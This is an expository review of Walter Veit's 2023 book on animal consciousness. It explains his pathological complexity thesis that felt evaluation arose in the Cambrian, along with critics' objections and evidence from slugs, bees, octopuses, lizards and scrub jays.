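# Walter Veit's "A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness"

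## How the book came about and what it proposes

*A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* is a short monograph by the philosopher Walter Veit, published by Routledge in June 2023. Its main claim is that feeling evolved around 540 million years ago because it let animals weigh competing actions on a single scale. Veit wanted to show that biologists can study the experience of other animals as they study any other evolved trait, and to sketch a theory of what experience is for.

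Veit uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience of any kind. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" Nagel thought that bats probably have experiences, but that humans could never know what those experiences are like. Veit addresses both which animals have experiences and what those experiences consist of.

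How matter could give rise to experience at all is an old puzzle. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's public defender, compared the appearance of consciousness in irritated nerve tissue to the appearance of the genie when Aladdin rubs his lamp. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the puzzle its current name, the hard problem, in 1995. He calls it an easy problem to explain how a brain tells red from green, sorts objects into kinds or produces a spoken report of what it sees, because the ordinary methods of cognitive science can make progress on such questions. Explaining these functions still seems to leave open why any of the processing comes with experience. In a later summary of the book, *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour* (2024), Veit says that this gap between function and experience is narrower for feelings of good and bad than for sensing or self-recognition, but he does not claim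 to have closed it.

Because the hard problem has no agreed solution, opinions about what is conscious range from nothing to everything. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish deny that anybody has experience in the sense that generates the problem. Other writers limit consciousness to humans, to mammals and birds, or to vertebrates; some add insects, crustaceans and octopuses, and a few add plants. Biopsychists attribute experience to every living thing, including bacteria, and panpsychists attribute it to all matter. Veit proposes judging these views by evolutionary theory. He argues that we should prefer an account in which consciousness arose by small steps to one that needs a sudden leap. This standard is useful among people who already regard consciousness as an evolved trait of animals, but it is less persuasive to panpsychists, who reject that premise.

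### From Darwin to Griffin

Veit presents the evolutionary explanation of consciousness as unfinished work. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the lower animals plainly feel pleasure and pain. He declined to speculate in print about how mind began, but in his private notes he wondered whether pleasure and pain always involve consciousness. In 1883, George Romanes, an early evolutionary psychologist, suggested, explicitly as speculation, that consciousness may have arisen from the need to make organisms avoid what harms them and seek what benefits them. Veit's theory builds on that suggestion, and he takes the phrase "dawn of subjectivity" in the title of his fourth chapter from Romanes.

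William James, whose 1890 textbook helped found American psychology, put consciousness at the centre of the discipline, but he meant human consciousness, which he studied by introspection. In 1913 John B. Watson published the manifesto of behaviourism, the movement that confined psychology to observable behaviour and excluded consciousness. Veit judges Watson less harshly than most historians do. Watson had spent a decade working on animals and was tired of being asked what the work could reveal about the human mind. He replied that anyone who made human consciousness the reference point for all behaviour was repeating the mistake of biologists before Darwin. Veit accepts this argument but rejects Watson's ban on consciousness.

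Veit models his approach on ethology, the study of animal behaviour in its natural and evolutionary setting. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz, Nikolaas Tinbergen and Karl von Frisch, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973, explained patterns of behaviour by their survival value, as other biologists explained anatomy. Lorenz, who had a medical degree, also held that nobody can tell healthy behaviour from disturbed behaviour without knowing the way of life for which the animal evolved. Later writers mostly overlooked this point, but Veit adopts it, and it is the source of the word "pathological" in the book's central term.

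Donald Griffin asked for experience to be treated the same way. As a Harvard undergraduate in 1938, he had discovered with Robert Galambos that bats navigate by echo. According to Veit's doctoral thesis, *Health, Agency, and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2022), Nagel was visiting Griffin's institution in 1973–74 when he wrote up the bat essay, and Griffin felt compelled to answer it. He answered with a 1976 book, *The Question of Animal Awareness*, and a programme he called cognitive ethology. Its practitioners would watch animals in the wild, run controlled experiments and reason about evolution to find out what mental experience does for animals facing the problems of their natural lives.

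Griffin broke a taboo, but his programme never grew large. Many scientists came to associate its name with anecdotes and with reading human feelings into animals. The study of animal cognition flourished and gained a journal, *Animal Cognition*, in 1998, but its researchers took cognition to mean information processing and left out experience. Griffin wrote in the journal's first issue that overcoming resistance to the idea of evolutionary continuity in conscious experience might be "the final, crowning chapter of the Darwinian revolution". Veit named his last chapter after this remark.

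Veit judges the progress since then more cautiously in the book than in his thesis. In the thesis he said that a genuine field began with two events, the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness in 2012 and the founding of the journal *Animal Sentience* in 2015. In the book he cites the same events but says that a Darwinian study of the mind is still far off. The later judgement seems better, because the parallel with ethology is imperfect. Lorenz could watch a goose roll an egg, but nobody can directly observe what the goose experiences. Griffin blamed the delay mainly on the lack of reliable methods for detecting experience in other species.

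### Working from the bottom up

Veit calls the usual way of studying consciousness top-down. Researchers begin with human experience and people's reports of it, build a theory, and then check which other animals meet its criteria. Researchers taking a bottom-up approach would begin with the simplest forms of experience, ask how these helped the animals that first had them, and treat the human mind as a late and special case. In his view, the science of consciousness that took shape in the 1990s has "at best been a science of human consciousness". He says in *Précis of A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2025) that he does not mean to disparage the field and shares its aim of rigour.

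The complaint is that scientists mostly justified experiments on animals by what the work could teach them about people. In research on blindsight, for example, monkeys stood in for human patients. People with this condition, which follows damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing an object yet can use visual information about it, and monkeys with similar damage behave in much the same way. Veit (2025), in *Animal consciousness*, still credits this work with persuading many researchers that consciousness is not unique to humans.

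Using humans as the template also distorts judgments about what is normal. A person who saw as poorly as a European mole would have a disorder, but nothing is wrong with the mole. Human eyesight isn't defective either just because a peregrine falcon sees better at a distance. Each species has its own norms, which depend on how it lives.

Veit still treats human experience as an important piece of evidence. In the book's second chapter, *The Explanandum* (2023), he writes that a starting point and a target need not be the same thing. This concession matters more than he acknowledges, because although his theory may work from the bottom up, much of the evidence still starts with humans. Several of the tests he goes on to recommend depend on results in people for their credibility. In trace conditioning, for instance, an animal must learn to connect two stimuli separated by a short interval.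 Success counts as a sign of consciousness because humans seem to manage it only when they are aware of the stimuli.

Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, Veit starts from undisputed cases of consciousness, such as pain, taste and vision, rather than a strict definition, and he expects the concept to change as the science advances. He also doubts that consciousness has a sharp boundary. In the thesis, he argues that some creatures, perhaps nematode worms, may be neither conscious nor non-conscious but something in between, though he adds that his theory would still hold if consciousness had appeared abruptly.

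### Five dimensions of experience

If experience comes in kinds and degrees, asking whether an animal is conscious addresses only part of the question. Veit uses the term phenomenological complexity for the whole variety of experience within and across species. He breaks it into parts by adapting a scheme published in 2020 by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, the behavioural ecologist Alexandra Schnell and the comparative psychologist Nicola Clayton.

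| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory experience | How finely an animal consciously tells stimuli apart, sense by sense | A falcon makes out detail at distances where a human sees a blur |
| Evaluative experience | How good or bad things feel, and in how many ways | Pain feels bad and comfort feels good |
| Experience of self | How far an animal separates itself from the world and from other subjects | An elephant recognises that its own body is the obstacle in a task |
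| Unity at a moment | Whether everything an animal experiences at one time belongs to a single stream | A person sees, smells and tastes a meal together |
| Unity over time | Whether experiences join up from one moment to the next, and across longer spans | A person sees leaves blowing in the wind, not a series of stills |

The fourth dimension, unity, is the least intuitive because most people have only ever had unified experience. Birch and his co-authors illustrate how unity can fail with patients who had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut to treat severe epilepsy. When asked to say what they see, these patients describe the right side of the visual field, but when asked to draw it with their left hand, they draw what is on the left. They may have two streams of experience, so an animal whose brain halves are poorly connected might have two as well.

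Veit made small changes to the scheme. He replaces the original term "perceptual richness" with "sensory richness" because "perceptual" suggests vision above the other senses. He insists on the word "hedonic" for felt evaluation, since scientists also use "valence" and "fear" for brain processes that an animal may not feel. The original scheme splits visual richness into how much an animal takes in at once, how fine a difference it can notice, and how well it can sort what it sees into categories. It counts one species as richer than another if it scores higher on two of the three. Veit objects that a species might score slightly lower on two and much higher on the third.

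The scheme does not rank animals overall, and it should not, because an animal can have a rich sense of smell but a limited sense of self. It also leaves open whether a given animal has any experience at all. Birch, Schnell and Clayton drew up profiles for elephants, crows and their relatives, and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), and labelled the profiles conjectures.

### From environmental to pathological complexity

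The dimensions describe what needs explaining. Veit took the form of his explanation from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who put forward the environmental complexity thesis in 1996. The thesis is that cognition has the function of helping an agent cope with complexity in its environment. Godfrey-Smith meant it to capture an idea common among earlier evolutionary thinkers, above all Herbert Spencer and John Dewey. When an animal's environment varies in ways that matter to it, the animal benefits from being able to detect the variation and adjust its behavior.

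Veit's pathological complexity thesis closely follows the wording of Godfrey-Smith's thesis. It holds that consciousness has the function of helping an agent respond to pathological complexity. Veit wants to explain consciousness, whereas Godfrey-Smith wanted to explain cognition, which can occur without feeling. Veit also replaces the complexity of the environment with the complexity of the trade-offs an organism must solve over its whole life to maximise its fitness. These trade-offs depend on the animal as much as on its environment. Veit gives the example of the brushtail possum, an Australian marsupial that will eat unguarded fledglings. The nest is an opportunity for the possum, while the possum is a danger to the fledglings, so the two species face quite different problems in the same environment.

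The change also lets Veit draw on life-history theory, which models how organisms divide time and resources among growth, survival and reproduction. He proposes to measure pathological complexity by the number of parameters and constraints in these models, and regards this as an improvement on the older thesis. The measurement may not be feasible for a real animal, and he concedes that realistic models soon become unwieldy.

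### The thesis, the articles and the chapters

The book grew out of the doctorate that Veit completed at the University of Sydney in 2022. His main supervisor, Paul Griffiths, supported it with money from a project on the philosophy of medicine, which helps to explain why a book about animal minds covers health at such length. Godfrey-Smith was also one of his supervisors. Veit spent almost half a year in Clayton's laboratory at Cambridge, and Clayton later wrote the foreword. Her warm recommendation is not disinterested, since she hosted Veit and co-authored the five-dimension scheme.

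Much of the book had been published before. Veit first stated the thesis in a short commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022, then set it out at length in "Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness", an article in *Biological Theory* that became chapter 4. Two more 2022 articles in the same journal became chapters 3 and 5, and a paper in *Synthese* became chapter 1. Other writers had also looked for the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian explosion, the period beginning about 540 million years ago when most major animal body plans appeared. Godfrey-Smith, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, and Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt had all published books on the subject since 2016, and Veit doubts he would have risked writing his own without them.

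The six chapters build on one another. In the first, Veit makes the historical case for a Darwinian science of consciousness, argues that health is a natural phenomenon, and introduces the pathological complexity thesis. In the second, he reviews the five dimensions and the experiments that bear on each. In the third, he compares the dimensions to see which could have come first, sets aside those that probably came later, and settles on evaluative experience. In the fourth, he presents the core of the theory, which is that Cambrian animals with new appendages had many more possible actions to choose from, and feeling gave them an efficient way to choose.

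In the fifth chapter, Veit discusses living animals and pairs each group with the dimension it best helps us understand: sensory experience in snails and slugs, evaluation in insects, selfhood in octopuses, unity in fish and reptiles, and the experience of time in crows and their relatives. In the sixth, he returns to Griffin and assesses the project's progress. He closes with ways to refine the framework and use it to improve animal welfare, and suggests that research on animal minds may one day help people understand artificial ones.

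## The argument that feeling evolved to weigh actions against each other

Veit argues for putting evaluation first in chapter 3 and gives his account of why it appeared in the Cambrian in chapter 4. Both arguments depend on what he means by pathological complexity.

### What pathological complexity is

In a 2023 reply to critics, Veit distinguishes pathological complexity, the difficulty of an organism's lifetime trade-offs, from its measure, the number of parameters and constraints in a life-history model.

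A small bird in winter illustrates such a model, though the example is not Veit's. Every hour the bird can feed in the open or hide in a hedge. The better choice depends on the model's parameters: the bird's fat reserves, the hours left before dark, the amount of food in each place and the chance that a hawk comes by. The constraints are that the bird cannot feed and hide at once, and that it starves when its reserves run out. A biologist can find the best choice for every level of fat by starting from the last evening of winter and working backwards hour by hour. The model becomes more complex if the bird must also find a mate or feed chicks. Veit names length of life, the number of life stages, a varied environment and predators among the things that add complexity.

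Every living thing, including bacteria, faces some pathological complexity, so complexity alone cannot make a creature conscious. Veit claims that the benefits of feeling began to outweigh its drawbacks when complexity rose steeply. He uses the "function" of consciousness to mean the reason conscious animals had higher fitness than their competitors. He doubts that any single role could explain all the kinds of experience animals now have.

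The number of parameters in a problem is only a rough guide to how hard it is, because a problem with many parameters may be easy if they hardly affect one another, and a problem with few may be very hard. The philosopher David Spurrett complained that Veit's descriptions of pathological complexity were inconsistent, since Veit had also written of complex bodies with many "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of independent ways in which a body can vary. Veit replied that degrees of freedom are a cause of pathological complexity and not its definition. This clears up the wording but doesn't make the number of parameters a better measure of difficulty.

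Veit connects this argument to health because he thinks health also depends on trade-offs. He holds that each organism has a best life-history strategy, and that any departure from it is pathological unless it is due to chance. He argues that nobody can say whether an animal with a broken bone is less healthy than one with an infection without a common measure, and that this measure has to be fitness. An animal deciding what to do also needs a common measure, but it cannot calculate its fitness, so Veit thinks it uses pleasure and pain instead.

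The parallel explains the name "pathological" better than it supports the theory. Biologists may need a scale for comparing injuries even if animals don't need one for comparing actions, and a reader can accept Veit's view of feeling but reject his view of health. The neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka found the term confusing for this reason. Veit conceded that "life history complexity" might have confused fewer people, but kept his own term to stress trade-offs.

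### Why evaluation comes first

In chapter 3, Veit eliminates each dimension of experience that the earliest conscious animals could have lacked, starting with unity and continuity over time. In the book review *Hedonic valence at the core of consciousness*, Meertens (2024) explains that Veit regards these two dimensions as ways of organising experience, so there must already be some experience to organise.

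Sensing and the experience of self are harder to remove, because many theories of consciousness start with one or the other. Veit objects that both could apparently work without experience. An animal might detect a shadow and swim away, or distinguish its own movements from those of the water, without feeling anything. He thinks evaluation is different because it directly affects what the animal does. Veit writes that the felt aspect of evaluation "constitutes its function, that is, to matter to the organism".

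Veit thinks the other dimensions of consciousness evolved after evaluation. Sensory experience grew out of evaluation as animals came to distinguish more kinds of stimuli. Self-awareness developed as they got better at telling stimuli inside the body from those outside it. He thinks both followed fairly quickly, still within the Cambrian, while the unity of experience and the sense of time flowing came later and vary more between species.

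The neurobiologist Daichi Suzuki pointed out that the core of the vertebrate evaluative system lies beneath the cortex, in old parts of the brain such as the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that rates how urgent a need is. Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, calls this strong evidence that evaluation came before sensing. The anatomy does show that evaluation is old, but it gives no clear reason to think evaluation came first, because Suzuki describes the periaqueductal grey as working together with the superior colliculus, a neighbouring structure that selects targets.

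Meertens finds it intuitive that a vague sense of hunger or pain should be among the most basic experiences, but doubts that this narrows the gap between matter and experience. Explaining why feeling would have been useful does not explain how a nervous system produces it. Even an explanation of how evaluation came to be felt might not cover colour, selfhood or unity. Veit would then have split one hard question into five. Meertens sees a possible advantage in this, since researchers could work on the questions separately.

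Meertens's other worry, which is more damaging, is that some insects seem to register sensory stimuli in detail with little sign of evaluating them. Veit allows that an animal lineage might have lost felt evaluation after it stopped being useful. Meertens replies that if an animal can lose felt evaluation and remain conscious, then it is not necessary for consciousness, and researchers would have to test for each dimension separately. Veit can still say that evaluation came first historically, but he cannot use its absence as a sign that an animal feels nothing.

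### The Cambrian hypothesis

Veit defines an action as something an organism does that keeps it from doing something else it could be doing. Plants mostly do things in parallel. A root can take up water while a leaf turns to the light, whereas a crawling animal can go in only one direction at a time. The number of alternatives rose enormously once animals had legs, claws and flexible bodies. In *Pathological Complexity and the Function of Consciousness in Nature*, Veit (2025) calls this increase a combinatorial explosion.

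A simple calculation, which is not Veit's, shows how quickly the number of possible comparisons grows. An animal with three movable parts, each with four positions, can adopt 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 postures, which form 2,016 different pairs. With six such parts, it has 4,096 postures and 8,386,560 pairs. If the animal needed a separate rule for choosing between the postures in each pair, it would then need more than eight million rules. It would need only 4,096 values if it could rate every posture on one scale and choose the highest.

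A common scale greatly reduces the number of rules an animal needs. But the number of postures still grows exponentially with the number of parts, so the scale cannot make the problem manageable unless the animal can also ignore most of its options. An animal with a consistent order of preference would not need millions of rules either, even if it had no idea how much better one option was than the next.

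The idea of a single scale is older than Veit's theory. The ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in 1975 that an animal must weigh courses of action in a common currency, at a point in its control system where all its motives meet. The neuroscientist Michel Cabanac identified the currency with pleasure in 1992, and in 1996 proposed that this was how consciousness began. Veit credits Cabanac as his main inspiration and says he wants to renew attention to the idea. He adds a link to life-history theory and a much earlier date for the origin of consciousness. In his preface, Veit lists Cabanac among those who limit consciousness to mammals, birds and other reptiles, a group that arose some 200 million years after the Cambrian explosion began. The common-currency idea therefore does not settle when feeling began, and Veit needs separate evidence that it began in the Cambrian.

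Veit calls the first conscious animals "Benthamite creatures", after Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who held that pleasure and pain govern what we do. The name also follows Daniel Dennett, who had named other stages in the evolution of mind after thinkers such as B. F. Skinner and Karl Popper. A Benthamite creature would have felt a faint pull towards some actions and away from others, and this feeling would have briefly summarised a great deal of unconscious processing. The creature would not have experienced what it saw or touched, although its nervous system would already have been processing that information, and it would not have known why anything felt good or bad.

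Veit also uses the hypothesis to explain the fossil record. In the Ediacaran period, just before the Cambrian, some large mobile animals grazed on the microbial mats that covered the sea floor. As the mats declined, so did these animals. Veit suggests that they lacked a common currency for comparing options, and so could not make good use of the more complex bodies that might have given them another way to live. Ginsburg and Jablonka objected that these animals had lasted for 33 million years, so their ways of evaluating things must have suited their bodies. Veit answered that he meant this as one cause of the decline among several. The answer is fair, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because fossils do not show which animals had a common currency.

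Veit says both that new appendages made feeling worthwhile and that feeling was a precondition for the spread of new body plans. Both can be true if each small gain in one made the next gain in the other possible, and he does describe such a ratchet. Meertens asks what started it. She thinks Veit never makes clear whether "degrees of freedom" refers to movement, learning or self-control, or why freedom first increased. If it increased because animals could sense more and so had more to act on, then sensing played a larger early role than Veit allows.

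### Whether the scale has to be felt

The calculation above doesn't require an animal to feel the 4,096 values. A computer program could keep them in a list and pick the largest. In *How to Live in the Moment* (2025), the philosophers Christian de Weerd and Leonard Dung argue against judging hypotheses about consciousness mainly by evolutionary reasoning, using Veit's theory as an example. De Weerd later applied this objection to Veit's book, arguing that the Cambrian evidence may show that animals needed to evaluate their options, but that it supports unconscious evaluation just as well. De Weerd therefore proposes a weaker thesis, PCT*, which holds that coping with high pathological complexity requires evaluation but implies nothing about consciousness. Veit's account of appendages, trade-offs and the Ediacaran animals fits PCT* equally well. De Weerd argues that replying that consciousness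 became "worth having" in the Cambrian would assume that consciousness does the evaluating, which is the point in dispute.

Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, accepts that Cambrian animals needed a common currency and names two unconscious candidates, one of which is unconscious liking. The psychologists Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty participants poured themselves more after happy faces and less after angry ones than a control group did, but reported no change in how they felt. In a second experiment, participants took one sip and rated the drink as tastier and worth more money after happy faces. Pober concludes that a state can function as pleasure does without being felt.

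The other candidate is the brain's reward system, which learns by comparing the reward it predicted with the reward that arrived. The usual rule is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

If an animal expects a food to be worth 10 and gets 6, and its learning rate is one half, it will value that food at 8 next time. Much of this process is unconscious in people. In one experiment that Pober cites, participants worked for sums of money shown to them subliminally. Even so, larger sums produced more activity in brain areas linked to motivation. Pober thinks the reward system, or a simpler forerunner, probably evolved before any kind of pleasure, because a feeling doesn't last. Having felt better after eating yesterday helps an animal little today unless it has stored what it did.

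These findings weaken Veit's case but do not establish the order of events that Pober proposes. The experiments involved modern humans, in whom unconscious liking may have developed alongside conscious pleasure or after it. Participants may also have had weak feelings that they did not report. Pober traces the reward system with confidence only to the common ancestor of mammals, which lived long after the Cambrian. Pober also argues that natural selection favours the unconscious version because it needs fewer resources, but nobody has measured the difference.

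Fischer and Barrett raised a similar objection in a special issue of the journal *Philosophia* on the book. In December 2025 Veit declined to answer de Weerd on this point, saying he would do so in *Philosophia*, where he would also respond to Pober and to Fischer and Barrett. His preferred reply appears in his 2023 exchange with Spurrett, who had raised the problem earlier. Veit granted that animals could in principle solve their trade-offs unconsciously and that evolution might have found other solutions, but maintained that feeling was efficient and probably easier to evolve than the alternatives.

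Spurrett suggested one alternative, an unconscious ranking of actions that roughly tracks fitness. Veit objected that a ranking gives only an order, while an animal that is both tired and thirsty needs to know how much better drinking would be than sleeping, and needs a neutral point between good and bad. This is a good argument for a scale with amounts, but it does not show that the amounts must be felt, because the reward system Pober describes also deals in amounts and works largely without awareness.

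Veit has another possible reply. Frankish (2025), in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, asked how felt valence could move an animal to act. Veit answered that feeling bad just is a certain state of the system that coordinates the whole animal's behaviour. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what the feeling adds, but Veit would still have to explain why some evaluations are felt and others are not. He accepts that many evaluative processes are unconscious, and he has said that a common currency would imply consciousness or at least strongly indicate it. But unconscious liking and reward learning also look like common currencies. Until he can explain how the felt currency differs from these, PCT* is the better-supported thesis.

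### Learning and prediction as rival starting points

Ginsburg and Jablonka also place the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian, but they tie it to learning. Their marker is unlimited associative learning, the ability to learn the value of a new combination of stimuli or actions and build further learning on the result. This requires several abilities, including perception, memory, evaluation and some way for the animal to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Ginsburg and Jablonka think consciousness arises when these abilities combine, while Veit thinks a sufficiently complex evaluative system is enough and the other abilities came later.

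Veit thinks Ginsburg and Jablonka's list owes too much to human experience. He also points out that they call this kind of learning a sign that an animal is definitely conscious, so simpler creatures could feel without it, though this isn't evidence that such creatures existed. Ginsburg and Jablonka reasonably ask him what comb jellies and jellyfish lack, since these animals evaluate stimuli but he presumes they feel nothing. Their own view is that these animals just respond to whichever signal is strongest or most sudden. Veit answers that evaluation has to take place in a common currency, and that researchers could look for one by testing whether jellyfish trade one need against another.

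Pober's point about memory supports Ginsburg and Jablonka. If an evaluation is of little use until an animal can store it, evaluation and learning probably evolved together. Veit can reply that a feeling might have told an animal to stop or continue what it was already doing, with no need for memory beyond the moment. That would be useful, but bacteria do something similar when they keep swimming as conditions improve and change direction as conditions worsen, and Veit does not think bacteria feel anything. If he makes the first feeling this simple, it becomes less clear why an animal had to feel it.

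Suzuki doubts that evaluation could have come first, because an animal needs something to evaluate. A creature with nothing but pleasure and pain would live in a "hedonic dream". Suzuki would start with prediction, which combines perception and evaluation because the animal represents both what is about to happen and how much it matters. An earlier paper, *A General Model of and Lineage-Specific Ground Plans for Animal Consciousness* (Suzuki 2022), built its model from assumptions that Ginsburg and Jablonka share with Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt.

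Veit answers the worry about the dream well by pointing out that a Benthamite creature would still have sensed its surroundings, only unconsciously. His case against the prediction theory is weaker. He says that the theory is too narrow, because the warmth of the sun or the ache of an old injury is more than a prediction, and too broad, because immune systems and bacteria also make predictions. Suzuki narrows it by requiring predictions that extend over time and include evaluation, and Veit replies that evaluation must then provide the explanation. Yet he admits in the same article that bacteria also evaluate things. Both theories need a further condition to exclude bacteria, so breadth is no reason to prefer one to the other.

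Suzuki also questions whether consciousness is an adaptation. The basic brain architecture behind it may have no specific function of its own, like the arrangement of forelimb bones shared by four-limbed vertebrates. Development keeps that arrangement in place while natural selection modifies it into wings, flippers or hands. Ginsburg and Jablonka similarly compare consciousness to life, which has no function but makes new functions possible.

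Veit replies that snakes lost their forelimbs when the limbs were no longer useful enough to justify the resources they used, and that animals would likewise have lost the resource-intensive neural machinery of consciousness if it had brought no benefit. He adds that Suzuki believes this machinery evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, which would be surprising if it were useless. Both are good reasons to think that the machinery is an adaptation. But if experience were a by-product of useful machinery, it would still have appeared in all three groups and lasted as long as animals needed the machinery.

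## Which animals the book treats as conscious, and how its claims could be tested

If feeling evolved to help animals choose between actions, an animal's way of life should give some clue to what it feels. Veit follows up this idea in chapter 5, which ends with profiles of gastropods (snails and slugs), insects, octopuses and corvids (crows and their relatives). The profiles are his own estimates of how rich each dimension of these animals' experience is. He labels them hypothetical and bases them on what biologists know about each group's behaviour, senses and ecology.

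Veit's claims about the simplest of these animals are mostly conditional. In the 2022 article the chapter is based on, he asks what kind of experience would be useful to snails or insects if they had any. He says he is not offering proofs or arguing that these animals must be conscious.

### Snails, slugs and insects

Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that gastropods might feel good or bad while having almost no sensory experience, and that insects might have rich sensory experience without anything feeling good or bad. Veit welcomes the first possibility because it would show that evaluative experience can exist on its own, but the second would threaten his theory.

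The main evidence about gastropods comes from *Aplysia*, a genus of large sea slugs. Veit describes experiments in which researchers paired the smell of shrimp with an electric shock. Afterwards the slugs froze and stopped feeding when they smelled shrimp, and they withdrew or tried to escape if they were also touched lightly. Injured gastropods also stay unusually sensitive for some time. Veit thinks a lasting, fear-like state would be useful to them. Slugs cannot tend a wound, but they heal well, and some sea slugs can even survive as a head after shedding the rest of their body, including the heart. An injured slug therefore gains from being careful until it has recovered.

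These experiments show that a bad event can change a slug's behaviour for a long time. Terry Walters, who did much of the research, is more cautious than Godfrey-Smith about concluding that slugs feel anything. The other half of the claim, that they lack sensory experience, is also uncertain. Godfrey-Smith grants that gastropods seem to have a rich sense of smell, and Veit allows in his thesis that they might have some sensory experience. Veit expects more of it in sea elephants, which are swimming, predatory snails with unusually good eyes. Those eyes fit his view that an active life makes rich senses worthwhile, but biologists already knew about them.

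Gastropods are not among the three groups in which Suzuki thinks the brain machinery for consciousness evolved. In *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, a later reply to commentators, Veit treats consciousness in both gastropods and insects as an open question. If slugs feel nothing, he loses his best living example of an animal with evaluation alone. That would not refute his thesis, which requires only that such animals existed in the Cambrian.

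Insects are a harder case for Veit, because they often ignore severe injuries and may go on eating while a predator eats them. Godfrey-Smith, relying on a 1984 review, wrote that nobody had seen an insect tend a wound. Veit points out that the same review cites an experiment in which cockroaches groomed a puncture in the abdomen. Godfrey-Smith conceded that he should not have mentioned grooming.

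Veit also explains why an insect might not need pain. An adult insect's hard body mostly cannot repair itself, and many adults have only a short time to reproduce, so they gain little by protecting an injury. Larvae must survive to adulthood, and fruit fly larvae become more sensitive after an injury, although their eyes are much simpler than the adults'. Veit concludes that an insect could lack pain and still feel hunger or thirst.

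Veit finds support for insect consciousness in experiments on mood. Honeybees behaved more pessimistically after researchers had shaken them, and bumblebees behaved more optimistically after an unexpected reward. But researchers found no sign that injured honeybees would dose themselves with painkillers. Veit adds that some insects may have lost consciousness over the course of evolution, since their nervous systems are so small.

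Veit is most persuaded by an experiment that Gibbons, Versace, Crump and colleagues (2022) report in *Motivational Trade-offs in Bumblebees*. They let bumblebees choose between feeders heated to 55 °C, a harmful temperature, and unheated ones. The hot feeders held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the unheated ones held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent. When both kinds held 40 per cent, the bees mostly avoided the heat. The weaker the unheated solution, the more they fed from the hot feeders. Because the bees chose between feeders using colours they had learned, they must have weighed the heat against the sugar in the brain and not just in the nerves that detect heat.

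This experiment is good evidence that bees do more than react to heat by reflex, and it weakens the case that they have only simple ways of evaluating things. To conclude that the bees feel something, one must also assume that animals use feelings to weigh heat against sugar. Veit's theory makes that same claim, so the experiment cannot support the theory without an independent reason to accept the assumption.

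### Octopuses, fish, reptiles and crows

Veit is more confident about octopuses, which he thinks plausibly have both sensory and evaluative experience, as most vertebrates do. He uses them to study the sense of self because their bodies work so differently from ours. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can explore and grasp with little direction from the brain. Veit cites Nesher and colleagues (2014), who found that a freshly severed arm will grab many objects but avoids octopus skin. The arms can therefore recognise octopus skin, which helps keep them from grabbing one another. Because they can do this without the brain, the finding is little evidence about whether the octopus experiences itself as a self.

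The evidence that octopuses feel pain is better. In *Behavioral and Neurophysiological Evidence Suggests Affective Pain Experience in Octopus*, Robyn Crook (2021) tested small octopuses in a three-chambered box. Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and kept the animal in a chamber it had previously liked. It later avoided that chamber, whereas octopuses injected with harmless salt water did not. In another test, octopuses injected with acid came to prefer the chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, but octopuses that had not received acid showed no such preference. Every octopus injected with acid also groomed the injection site, and the anaesthetic stopped this.

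A simple reflex would not explain why the octopuses later avoided one place and sought out another. They had apparently been in a lasting bad state, and they remembered where it began and where it ended. Researchers use the same tests to study pain in rats and mice. The inference that the octopuses consciously experienced this state depends on the comparison with rodents, and people's confidence that rats have such experiences depends on rats' likeness to humans. The experiment concerns evaluation, so it does not answer the chapter's question about the octopus's self.

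Veit uses fish and reptiles to examine the unity of experience, and in his thesis he calls them "natural split-brain patients". They lack the corpus callosum, the connection that surgeons cut in some epilepsy patients, and the halves of their brains communicate through smaller connections. Many also have eyes on the sides of the head, and each eye sends most of its signals to the opposite half of the brain. The studies Veit cites include A. Wallace Deckel's work on *Anolis* lizards, which are more aggressive towards rivals they see with the left eye.

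Veit asks whether such an animal could benefit from two separate streams of experience. One half of the brain might watch for predators, for example, while the other looked for food. But specialised brain halves do not show that there are two streams, since human brain halves also specialise. The idea also fits awkwardly with his theory. A lizard can run in only one direction at a time, so it has to combine what the two halves register before it acts. If feeling is a common currency, at least the evaluative part of the lizard's experience should be unified. Veit could reply that only the sensory part is divided.

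*Pathological Complexity Meets Phenomenological Complexity*, the published fifth chapter, uses corvids, many of which hide food and return for it later, as its model for the experience of time. In *Episodic-like Memory During Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays*, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts and wax moth larvae in trays of sand. Jays prefer fresh larvae to peanuts, but larvae rot. The birds learned that larvae were still good after 4 hours and had gone bad after 124. In the test, they searched mainly for larvae after the short interval and mainly for peanuts after the long one. Jays that had always found fresh larvae still searched for larvae after 124 hours. The researchers had removed the food before the test, so the birds could not have found it by smell.

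The jays evidently remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this memory "episodic-like" because the experiment could not show whether a jay relives the moment of hiding the food. Veit compares corvids with people who have aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. Such people can often say what happened, where and when without picturing it, so a jay might likewise know where its food is without any experience of the past.

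Veit, Heather Browning and colleagues, including Clayton, later applied all five dimensions to corvids in *Dimensions of Corvid Consciousness* (2025). They describe their account of what it is like to be a corvid as speculative.

### Plants and single cells

Veit excludes plants because they mostly do things in parallel, with no central system that chooses for the whole organism. He compares a plant to a company, which can act like an agent although it has no unified experience. He allows at most a very small probability that plants are conscious.

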